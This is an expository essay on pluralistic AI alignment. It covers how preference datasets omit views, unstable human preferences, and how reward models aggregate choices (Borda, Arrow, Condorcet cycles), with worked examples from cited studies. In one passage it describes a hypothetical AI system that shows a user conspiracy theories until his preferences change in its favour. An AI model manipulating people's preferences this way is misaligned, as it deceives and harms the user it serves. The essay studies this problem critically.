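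Zhang and colleagues tested how much candidate answers leave out. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a difficult conversation with one's mother, and recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four answers apiece. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also wrote the other three, which the researchers selected by hand so that two took opposite sides on a question of values and one was balanced.

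Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores.

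People within each country varied widely, but the five countries looked much alike. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, where 41% of the human scores fell. The models' scores spread out slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

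The 41% is the share of people whose score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension. It does not mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Random choice among the four answers would give 25%. When the researchers included the omitted cases, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although many still leaned towards survival values.

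Leaving out the defaults also makes people look more varied than they are. Each American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. At the usual rate of choosing the default, that left five or six non-default choices, about three per dimension. Even if everyone had picked at random among the three remaining answers, averages over three choices would have had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. The models' scores were averages over far more prompts, so chance affected them much less. People probably vary more than the models, but the study doesn't show by how much.

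The finding about candidate sets avoids these problems because it concerns only what the models wrote. On average across models, a set of four separate answers to a prompt contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. When a view is rare, each extra sample adds only a little to the chance of including it. A model that mentions memory in 5% of its answers will include it in fewer than one in five sets of four.

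Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, even though the instruction named neither. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four separate answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote the four together, it proposed talking through the neglected task in one and suggested in another that life was not all about productivity.

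### Why PRISM's varied raters were not enough

Kirk and colleagues worked hard to find people who would disagree, and they succeeded. Even when people asked the same question, such as whether God exists, their ratings differed. The models' ranking also changed with the topic and the raters' region. One Llama model fell seven places when only ratings from participants in Asia were counted.

But the candidate answers came from 21 models answering separately, so a rater with traditional values often had no traditional answer to choose. The models were also instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for several views in one answer.

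Zhang and colleagues replaced the raters with GPT-4o to separate the effect of the answers from that of the raters. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and had GPT-4o choose whichever candidate answer best expressed a given value, simulating a person who always wants, say, the most traditional answer available. They then trained Llama models on the choices and measured how often the trained model's answers expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after training on the chosen answers and then on pairs with direct preference optimisation.

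| Value the choices favoured | One model, separate answers | PRISM's 21 models, separate answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Asking a single model for differing answers made a large difference, while using 21 models instead of one hardly helped. The researchers tried four training methods on two sizes of Llama, and answers written together gave better results than PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons. In the exception, the smaller model learned from examples in its prompt and remained poor at expressing survival values.

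The same AI judge made the choices and scored the results. It agreed with the researchers' labels about 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Its errors matter less here because the experiment tested whether training could recover the judge's preferences, whatever they were. The experiment shows what is possible with better candidate answers, but it doesn't show what a developer would get from human raters, who are less consistent than this judge.

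The study tested only two broad dimensions of value, which the researchers acknowledge makes their negative result stronger than their positive one. A dataset that cannot reveal whether people want religious or secular advice is unlikely to reveal subtler preferences. But success on these dimensions does not guarantee that the four answers about a street will include memory, because that depends on what the model treats as a difference in values.

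### Answers without a settled view behind them

A wider choice helps only if people have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have none. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, a response now called a non-attitude.

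In other cases people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they may judge a treatment differently if they hear that 90% of patients survive rather than that 10% die. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both cases from measurement errors, as when a rater misreads the task or takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while others take it to mean "informative". A genuine preference should stay stable over time and when the question is reworded, fit the person's related attitudes and predict their behavior.

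Researchers looked for stable ratings in PRISM. They found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 20% of these pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

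Those 44 cases were in the analysis because their scores differed, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The researchers also classified them partly by content, assuming that nobody has a settled view of a greeting. Participants rated answers alongside other answers, so the same reply could fairly get a lower score when the others were better. Giving consistent scores on a slider is also harder than making consistent choices, since someone may rate an answer 60 one day and 80 the next and still prefer it to its rival both times.

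Differences in wording had more worrying effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 and a reworded version 0. Across pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

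Part of that link may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The link also makes filtering out inconsistent raters risky for pluralism, because it would remove many lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is switched. Fifty online workers compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. In four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

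People may forget a choice they made for good reasons, and paid workers may notice a swap but not bother to report it. Some participants who reported nothing still referred to the original answer in their explanations. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence of how weakly people hold such preferences than of whether they have any. Close calls still matter for training. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset, the reward model's performance fell much more if the reversed pairs were the closest ones.

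### When more than one answer will do

People can also have a clear view that a single choice cannot express. Someone happy with either of two answers still has to pick one, and the record then looks the same as if they had found the other unacceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. A Malaysian may accept either year, depending on how they interpret the question.

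Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work, and three people judged each one. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one of them. The researchers call this preference-validity compression, and warn that forcing people to choose one answer can create the agreement that developers believe they have found.

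The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had done so at random, an answer would have won over at least two of three people with probability

$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72,$$

and the same calculation with 0.72 in place of 0.65 gives a chance of about 80% that at least two of the three answers did so. The observed figure is almost exactly this. It follows from how readily people accepted answers and does not show that they agreed on which ones.

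Participants' written reasons are better evidence that their acceptances meant something. For instance, all three people who judged a prompt about a village proverb accepted practical advice, and two of them also accepted a less practical answer that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. The study had too few participants to show how often this happens elsewhere, but it shows that people will often accept several answers when given the opportunity, which a dataset of single choices cannot record.

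### Preferences that adapt to the options

Even a clear and stable preference may reflect what a person is used to. The philosopher Jon Elster took as his model the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes, decides that they are sour, and no longer wants them. Elster called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from learned ones. An adaptive preference tends to change back when the available options change back.

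A resident whose chatbot never mentions memory might stop wanting it to, much as the fox who can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. She might miss it at first and later find an answer that includes it beside the point. Her preference would still pass every test of genuineness that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, because she would make the same choice on every occasion, whatever the wording.

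Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the case in which the AI system itself changes what people want. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea and gives the first one a score of −100, but it turns him into a believer, who gives each later one 100. A common objective adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time:

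$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is what the system does at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ is Bob's state of mind at that step. If the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, his running total is −100, then 0, then 100. From the third step on, converting Bob scores better than leaving him alone, although he did not want it to happen.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences works if the developers ask him before he has changed. If he already believes in conspiracies when they ask, the system will keep him believing in them, and even push him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again later may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained.

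Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a fault in each. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the system often does nothing. The mathematics also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. If Bob were a resident who learned about step-free access from a chatbot and then began to care about kerbs, the equations could be the same, but most people would approve of the change.

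Training a chatbot on ratings of single answers gives it less incentive to change a person's tastes over months, though it can still learn to flatter raters or sound too certain. Even without that incentive, using language models can change the preferences that people later record in the data. When Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023, 84% of the participants had already used language models, directly or inside other products. Nobody knows how much this had changed what they liked in an answer, but later datasets will include fewer people who have never used them.

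Suppose 40% of residents would have preferred the answer about memory before they used chatbots, and a few years of use change the minds of a quarter of that group. The figure in the next dataset will be 30%. This correctly measures what residents now prefer, but it isn't independent evidence that the first chatbot was right to say little about memory. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers make this mistake when they treat preference data as uninfluenced by the model. They add that a personalised chatbot would not escape this feedback loop, since it would only replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

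Some critics conclude that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by changing what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts a preference that a system has induced with a commitment that a person has thought about, endorses and can still revise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that a general-purpose assistant instead follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. But someone still has to say what that ideal requires, and people will disagree partly because of the preferences they already have.

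### Choices are still evidence

Parents, schools, newspapers and neighbours shape everyone's preferences, and nobody proposes to ignore people's votes for that reason. If developers discounted every choice that had been influenced by something, they would have none left and would have to rely on their own views, which have been influenced too. A resident who says she wants safe crossings should not have to prove that she didn't get the idea from a chatbot.

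Unsettled preferences are also informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They also expect choices to be reliable when one answer is clearly better. Choices also seem to reflect more than a taste for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined English-language comparisons in Community Alignment and found that the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%.

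This is a good defence of using choices to decide between the answers people saw, provided that developers treat weak choices as weak evidence, but it does not extend to answers people were never shown. A million careful choices among safety, accessibility, greenery and comfort would be excellent evidence of how people value those four, but would not show how they value memory.

### What better elicitation can repair

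Missing options are the easiest of these problems to reduce. Developers can ask a model for differing answers, and they can also let people write what they wanted to see. In a preliminary study by Zhang and colleagues, about 200 people in each country could describe another response if none of those offered suited them. A resident could have brought up memory there even if none of the model's answers had mentioned it. However, writing takes more effort than choosing, and the researchers used the replies mainly to decide which dimensions to test in the large survey.

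To find out how settled a choice is, researchers can repeat a few items, reword them or change the order of the answers. They can also offer "no preference" as a response, or ask which answers are acceptable before asking which is best. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. In Community Alignment, people explained 44% of their choices, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Such explanations can show that two raters mean different things by "helpful". Repeating the question would not reveal this difference if each rater used the word consistently.

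Adaptation is harder to correct for, because nobody can ask a person what she would have wanted if she had never used a chatbot. Researchers could record how much AI each participant uses and seek out people who use little, though such people differ from heavy users in other ways. They could also use Elster's contrast between adapting and learning. Residents would choose between answers about streets, spend some weeks with a chatbot that regularly offers a wider range, and then choose again. If many of them began to prefer the answer about memory, their first choices probably depended partly on its absence. The wider range would have influenced them too, but they would at least know the alternatives when they chose again.

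## What happens to disagreement when many people's choices are combined?

Suppose the candidate answers cover all the main views, the raters are as varied as the public, and each has a settled preference. The developer still has to combine the raters' choices in one reward model, and this step can change the result.

Suppose 100 residents rank three answers to the question of what makes a good street. One answer is about safety, one is about memory and one is about parking. Of the residents, 55 rank safety first, memory second and parking third, while the other 45 rank memory first, parking second and safety third. Safety wins under majority rule because it beats both memory and parking by 55 votes to 45. But a reward model trained on the same residents' choices scores the memory answer highest.

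### How pooling ranks three answers

Suppose the developer compares all three pairs equally often and doesn't record who made each choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores determines how often one should beat the other. No set of scores can match these votes, because memory always beats parking, which requires an enormous gap between the two. But safety beats each of them by 55 to 45, which requires their scores to be equal. The closest fit gives memory a score of about 0.53, safety 0 and parking −0.99.

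| Comparison | Residents' votes | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over memory | 55% | 37% |
| Safety over parking | 55% | 73% |
| Memory over parking | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every prediction wrong, including the winner in the first, but it gets each answer's average win rate right. For example, it predicts that safety wins 37% of the time against memory and 73% against parking, which averages to the true figure of 55%. The averages match because, if the model predicted too few wins for an answer overall, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. The scores therefore follow the average win rates, which are 0.725 for memory, 0.55 for safety and 0.225 for parking.

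Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$, and there are $n$ answers, the pooled model ranks them by

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that usually gives a voter's first choice among three 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0.

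The theorem covers more than differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In the street example, the hidden context is the resident's group. It can also be the question the rater was answering. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on both kinds of data, a gap that could arise even if the raters agreed about everything.

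Preference training then exaggerates the pooled ranking. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model favours neither answer, the trained chatbot would write about memory roughly 200 times as often as about safety, although most residents prefer safety.

This outcome is defensible because memory may be the better compromise. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 residents rank safety last. The example also shows that pooling does not always favour the majority. But the result depends on parking, which is nobody's first choice, and this is harder to defend. If no candidate answer were about parking, safety would win by 55 to 45.

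*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the ranking can depend on how often each answer appears among the candidates, even with unlimited data. In the street example, if safety and memory appear equally often, memory ranks first when parking makes up more than a tenth of the candidates, and safety ranks first when it makes up less. Since a language model usually writes the candidates, how often it produces each answer can determine which of the residents' favourites ranks first.

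### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

An alternative is to rank answers by majority vote, one pair at a time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, found that this can fail because a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

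| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

In the Condorcet paradox, each voter ranks the options consistently, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. For example, 23 voters might prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8.

Three well-known rules produce three different winners here. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff first removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the circle, A's over B, which leaves B first. A reward model would rank C first, as the Borda count does. Its scores would not show the circle, because scores always form a consistent ranking.

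In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond any particular rule. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking compares all the options and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
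- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets all four, which means that one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

The Borda count fails the last condition. Suppose 36 of the 55 residents who favour safety falsely say that they prefer parking to memory. Memory's average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just below safety's 0.55, so safety comes first. The group's order of safety and memory has reversed even though no resident changed their own order of the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A lone paid rater who doesn't know how others will choose can hardly exploit this, but an organised campaign might. Changing the rule would not remove the problem entirely,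 because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when any of three or more options can win, every non-dictatorial rule for picking one winner sometimes rewards misreporting.

For AI training, Arrow's theorem means that no method based only on rankings can produce a single ranking that meets all four conditions, however much data a developer collects. It doesn't mean that all methods are equally bad or that fair aggregation is impossible. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that one has to relax the fourth condition, which leaves many reasonable rules.

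The theorem also doesn't show how often real preferences form circles. If residents differ only in how much traffic they want, and each likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, majority votes produce no circle. The theorem assumes that the group needs one ranking and that people supply only rankings. But a chatbot could give several answers, or different answers to different people, and raters could say how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

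### What a vote leaves out

A choice between two answers counts the same whether the rater cares a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. When the company trains the chatbot on users' choices, it learns to mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority, but some poorer students no longer find out how they could afford college.

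Suppose that reading about the grant costs each of 80 students 1 point of benefit and gives each of the other 20 students 10 points. The average benefit is

$$\frac{80\times(-1)+20\times 10}{100}=1.2,$$

so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. The vote is still 80 to 20 against it. A wheelchair user comparing answers about a street could be in the same position, if most neighbours mildly prefer reading about trees to reading about kerbs.

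Some kinds of disagreement don't cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the pooled model ranks answers by average benefit if people's judgements vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. Ordinary mistakes can fit this description, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because a particular group has a strong interest in a particular answer.

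Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences has its own danger, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful. People could also exaggerate how much they care.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal-sized groups rating summaries. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each score 1.33 on average, and medium ones score 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so the pooled model narrowly ranks them first.

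They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third preference in each political group, while the average score favoured the fourth. A modest change in how often each option appeared could change the Borda winner. Respondents picked one option rather than comparing pairs, so the scores are estimates from a model of choice. Nobody needs a collective answer to that question either, so the survey mainly shows that realistic opinions can produce the effect.

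### Why it matters who made which choice

Anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal which answer has the higher average score. Residents of two hypothetical towns repeatedly choose between safety and memory. In the first, everyone chooses safety 55% of the time. In the second, 60% of residents choose safety 90% of the time, and the rest choose it 2.5% of the time. Since $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.025=0.55$, both towns produce the same records.

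In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses safety with probability $p$ gives it a score $\ln(p/(1-p))$ higher than memory. The average difference is 0.20 in the first town, which favours safety. In the second it is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.025}{0.975}\approx -0.15,$$

which favours memory. More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this limit for people who always choose the answer they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues proved it for a wide range of models in which people choose with some randomness.

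Knowing which choices came from the same person can help, even if the developer doesn't know anyone's name or background. If the same resident compares the same pair twice, the two choices match about half the time in the first town and 87% of the time in the second. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to estimate how much people differ, and then partly correct the training objective. The correction is approximate, so it does not guarantee the answer with the highest average.

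They also explain why they aim for the average. Choices reveal only the differences between a person's scores. Adding 10 to every score one resident gives would therefore change none of her choices, but it could change which resident counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores give a ranking that such shifts cannot alter, and equal weights are the natural choice.

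This argument still assumes that consistency measures intensity. A resident who always picks the answer about memory may care deeply about it, or she may find it only slightly better every time. The wheelchair user and a neighbour with a consistent but trivial preference could look identical in the data. Linking a person's choices makes it possible to calculate the average score, but comparing scores between people requires a separate argument.

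Shirali and colleagues then considered a developer with far more information, who has one rater of every type compare each pair of answers. They studied direct methods, which, like DPO, need no reward model. One such method does reach the policy with the best average, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. If type $u$ chooses A with probability $p_u$, the odds that a unanimous vote goes to A are

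$$\prod_u\frac{p_u}{1-p_u},$$

and the logarithm of this product is the sum of the types' score differences. Unanimous votes therefore contain the information needed for the average.

Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of user, any direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which users disagree. With ten types who are each evenly split between two answers, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous, and the rest would be discarded. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computing power and storage.

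### How much of the disagreement is real?

Pooling people's ratings does more harm when their disagreement is real than when it comes only from mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite evidence of real disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. Xu and colleagues complain that major public datasets still keep only one label per example, either because only one person rated it or because the developers merged the ratings.

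Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined where raters disagreed in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters split on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The raters had also marked the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about these 405 posts, at least half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both. These raters seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for hate speech.

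A language model trained on the majority labels agreed with the majority on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the split ones. Training on the shares of votes did not significantly help. A version that learnt each rater's labels separately did not significantly help either, and its accuracy on split posts was 55%. But Muhumuza and colleagues averaged this version's predictions for the different raters, which pooled them again. They also scored every model against the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted a dissenting rater's view was marked wrong.

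When the model trained on majority labels was wrong about a post on the boundary between hate and offence, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the version that kept each rater's labels separate. Majority labels had removed the evidence that raters disagreed about these posts, so the model became overconfident about them.

With only three raters per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell a real minority view from one person's mistake. Suppose everyone agrees about a post, but each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time. If there are two possible labels, the three raters will split 27% of the time ($1-0.9^3-0.1^3$). Three raters can also get the majority view wrong when people really disagree. If 60% of the public would call a post hateful and 40% would not, the majority of three random raters will side with the smaller group 35% of the time.

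### Does keeping every rating change the model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how different ways of combining ratings affect a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, emotional awareness and stereotypical bias. Participants used a five-point scale and gave 27,375 ratings in total.

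Ali and colleagues report that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. These differences are smaller than they sound because they are in odds. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 26% of men did.

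Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. GPT-4o mini scored the models from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and there was a similar gap between models trained on white participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants', with the former scoring higher. The higher scores do not show that one group's ratings are better, because GPT-4o mini's scoring may be closer to that group's idea of emotional awareness. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so even a model trained on one group's ratings combines different views.

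The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues trained the models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each result with the untrained model.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
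| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive training can also be safer.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping disagreement, though. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave about three times as many labels as a majority vote, and the unanimous set was much smaller still. Also, three raters using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater.

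Averaging helps separate these explanations. Like majority voting, it leaves one label per answer and hides the disagreement, but it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using everyone's rating, including how strongly they felt, rather than from keeping their disagreement visible. Consistent with this, the team found that training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for training on the same ratings converted to "agree" or "disagree".

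Lower toxicity is also a different goal from pluralism, since a model could become less toxic while expressing only one view of gender. Ali and colleagues did not test whether minority views survived in the models' answers, so their study offers more support for the claim that aggregation matters than for the claim that keeping every rating preserves pluralism.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues respond to these problems by arguing that developers should choose a rule deliberately. Any method that trains one model on many people's choices already combines those choices somehow, usually in a way few people can see. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences or judgements, have spent decades working out which desirable properties each rule lacks. A developer who wants a widely acceptable default could choose the Borda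 count and control which candidate answers appear. One who wants the majority's favourite to win whenever there is one could choose ranked pairs.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make other decisions openly too, such as whose feedback to collect and whether to ask for comparisons, ratings or written comments. Developers could borrow from citizens' assemblies, which try to select a small group that represents a whole population. The researchers expect this approach to make systems fairer, improve feedback on factual questions and win wider public support. They also mention rules that select several answers or assign probabilities to them instead of picking a single winner.

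However, a question about streets has practically unlimited possible answers, unlike an election with its short list of candidates. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the options should be. The choice of options matters a great deal under a rule such as the Borda count, where including an answer about parking can change whether an answer about safety or one about memory wins.

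People may also disagree about the rule. Majority rule favors the 55 residents who prefer safety, and the Borda count favors the other 45, so each group has a reason to call the rule that favors it fair. Publishing the rule would let residents see why safety or memory had won and object to the reason, although it would not settle that dispute. Residents cannot do this when the result follows from a training formula and an unexamined mix of candidate answers.

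Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a precedent. When judges disagree, the majority's ruling is binding, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can use. Developers could similarly release each rater's choices along with the pooled result. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, but an update added the individual ratings. With such a record, the residents could recount their votes under a different rule.

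## Can people state their preferences and still have no say over the categories?

With a complete record of their votes, residents could recount them under a different rule. But the record would contain only votes on the answers they saw, in the terms the form allowed. If the council asked them to rate designs for safety, accessibility and comfort, a recount could not recover what someone wanted to say about memory.

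The hope that preference data secures pluralism often rests on a short argument:

1. Many people of many kinds contribute to the system.
2. The system counts everyone's preferences.
3. Therefore, the system is pluralist.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to calling averaged preferences "democratic", because averaging smooths over legitimate differences. The argument for calling them democratic has gaps even if the sample is perfect and the averaging is fair. Suppose all 1,000 residents of a district rate two designs for their street on those three qualities, and the council gives every rating equal weight.

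All the residents contribute, but only by rating designs, and somebody else chose both the designs and the qualities to rate them on. The council counts every preference, but only in terms of those qualities. A resident who wants to keep the old benches because her father used to sit there can give that design a high mark for comfort. The council will then record a wish for comfort, and may try to satisfy it by replacing the benches with softer ones.

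The conclusion may also be true only in a narrow sense. A chatbot trained on these ratings could explain the case for safety and the case for comfort, argue either on request, and match the residents' split between them. It would still leave out memory, even though it would be pluralistic in all three senses Sorensen and colleagues distinguish.

### Ontological flattening

Mushkani would call this outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism, because the residents have no authority over the categories. Such authority comes in degrees. In a consultation, people can speak, but nobody has to act on what they say. Co-design gives them influence over the categories, a right of appeal obliges a named person to answer their objections, and a veto lets them stop a release. Mushkani warns that it is easy to overstate participants' authority.

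Mushkani's term for the resulting loss is ontological flattening, in which a system turns contested, local meanings into fixed technical categories that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. It requires four conditions:

- The original meaning is contested, or depends on context or history.
- The system fixes it in a restricted category, proxy, aggregation rule or score.
- Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears, or survives only as noise.
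- The people affected have no meaningful way to challenge or revise the scheme, before or after its use.

Even a perfectly accurate count of sitters can flatten, because the objection is to letting that number decide which benches are "underused". Flattening therefore differs from bias and from measurement error, which better counting can correct. Mushkani accepts that computers need categories and regards some simplification as legitimate. The count would be acceptable if the council used it for a limited purpose, explained why, kept a record of objections and let residents have the label revised.

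The same count could therefore be flattening in one city and legitimate in another, depending on residents' rights. Flattening is harder to detect than a narrow range of answers because nobody can establish it by inspecting a model's outputs. Oddly, the definition also implies that there would be no flattening if residents dropped memory from the form through an open procedure and could restore it later, even though the form would omit just as much.

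### From 634 concepts to one preferred image

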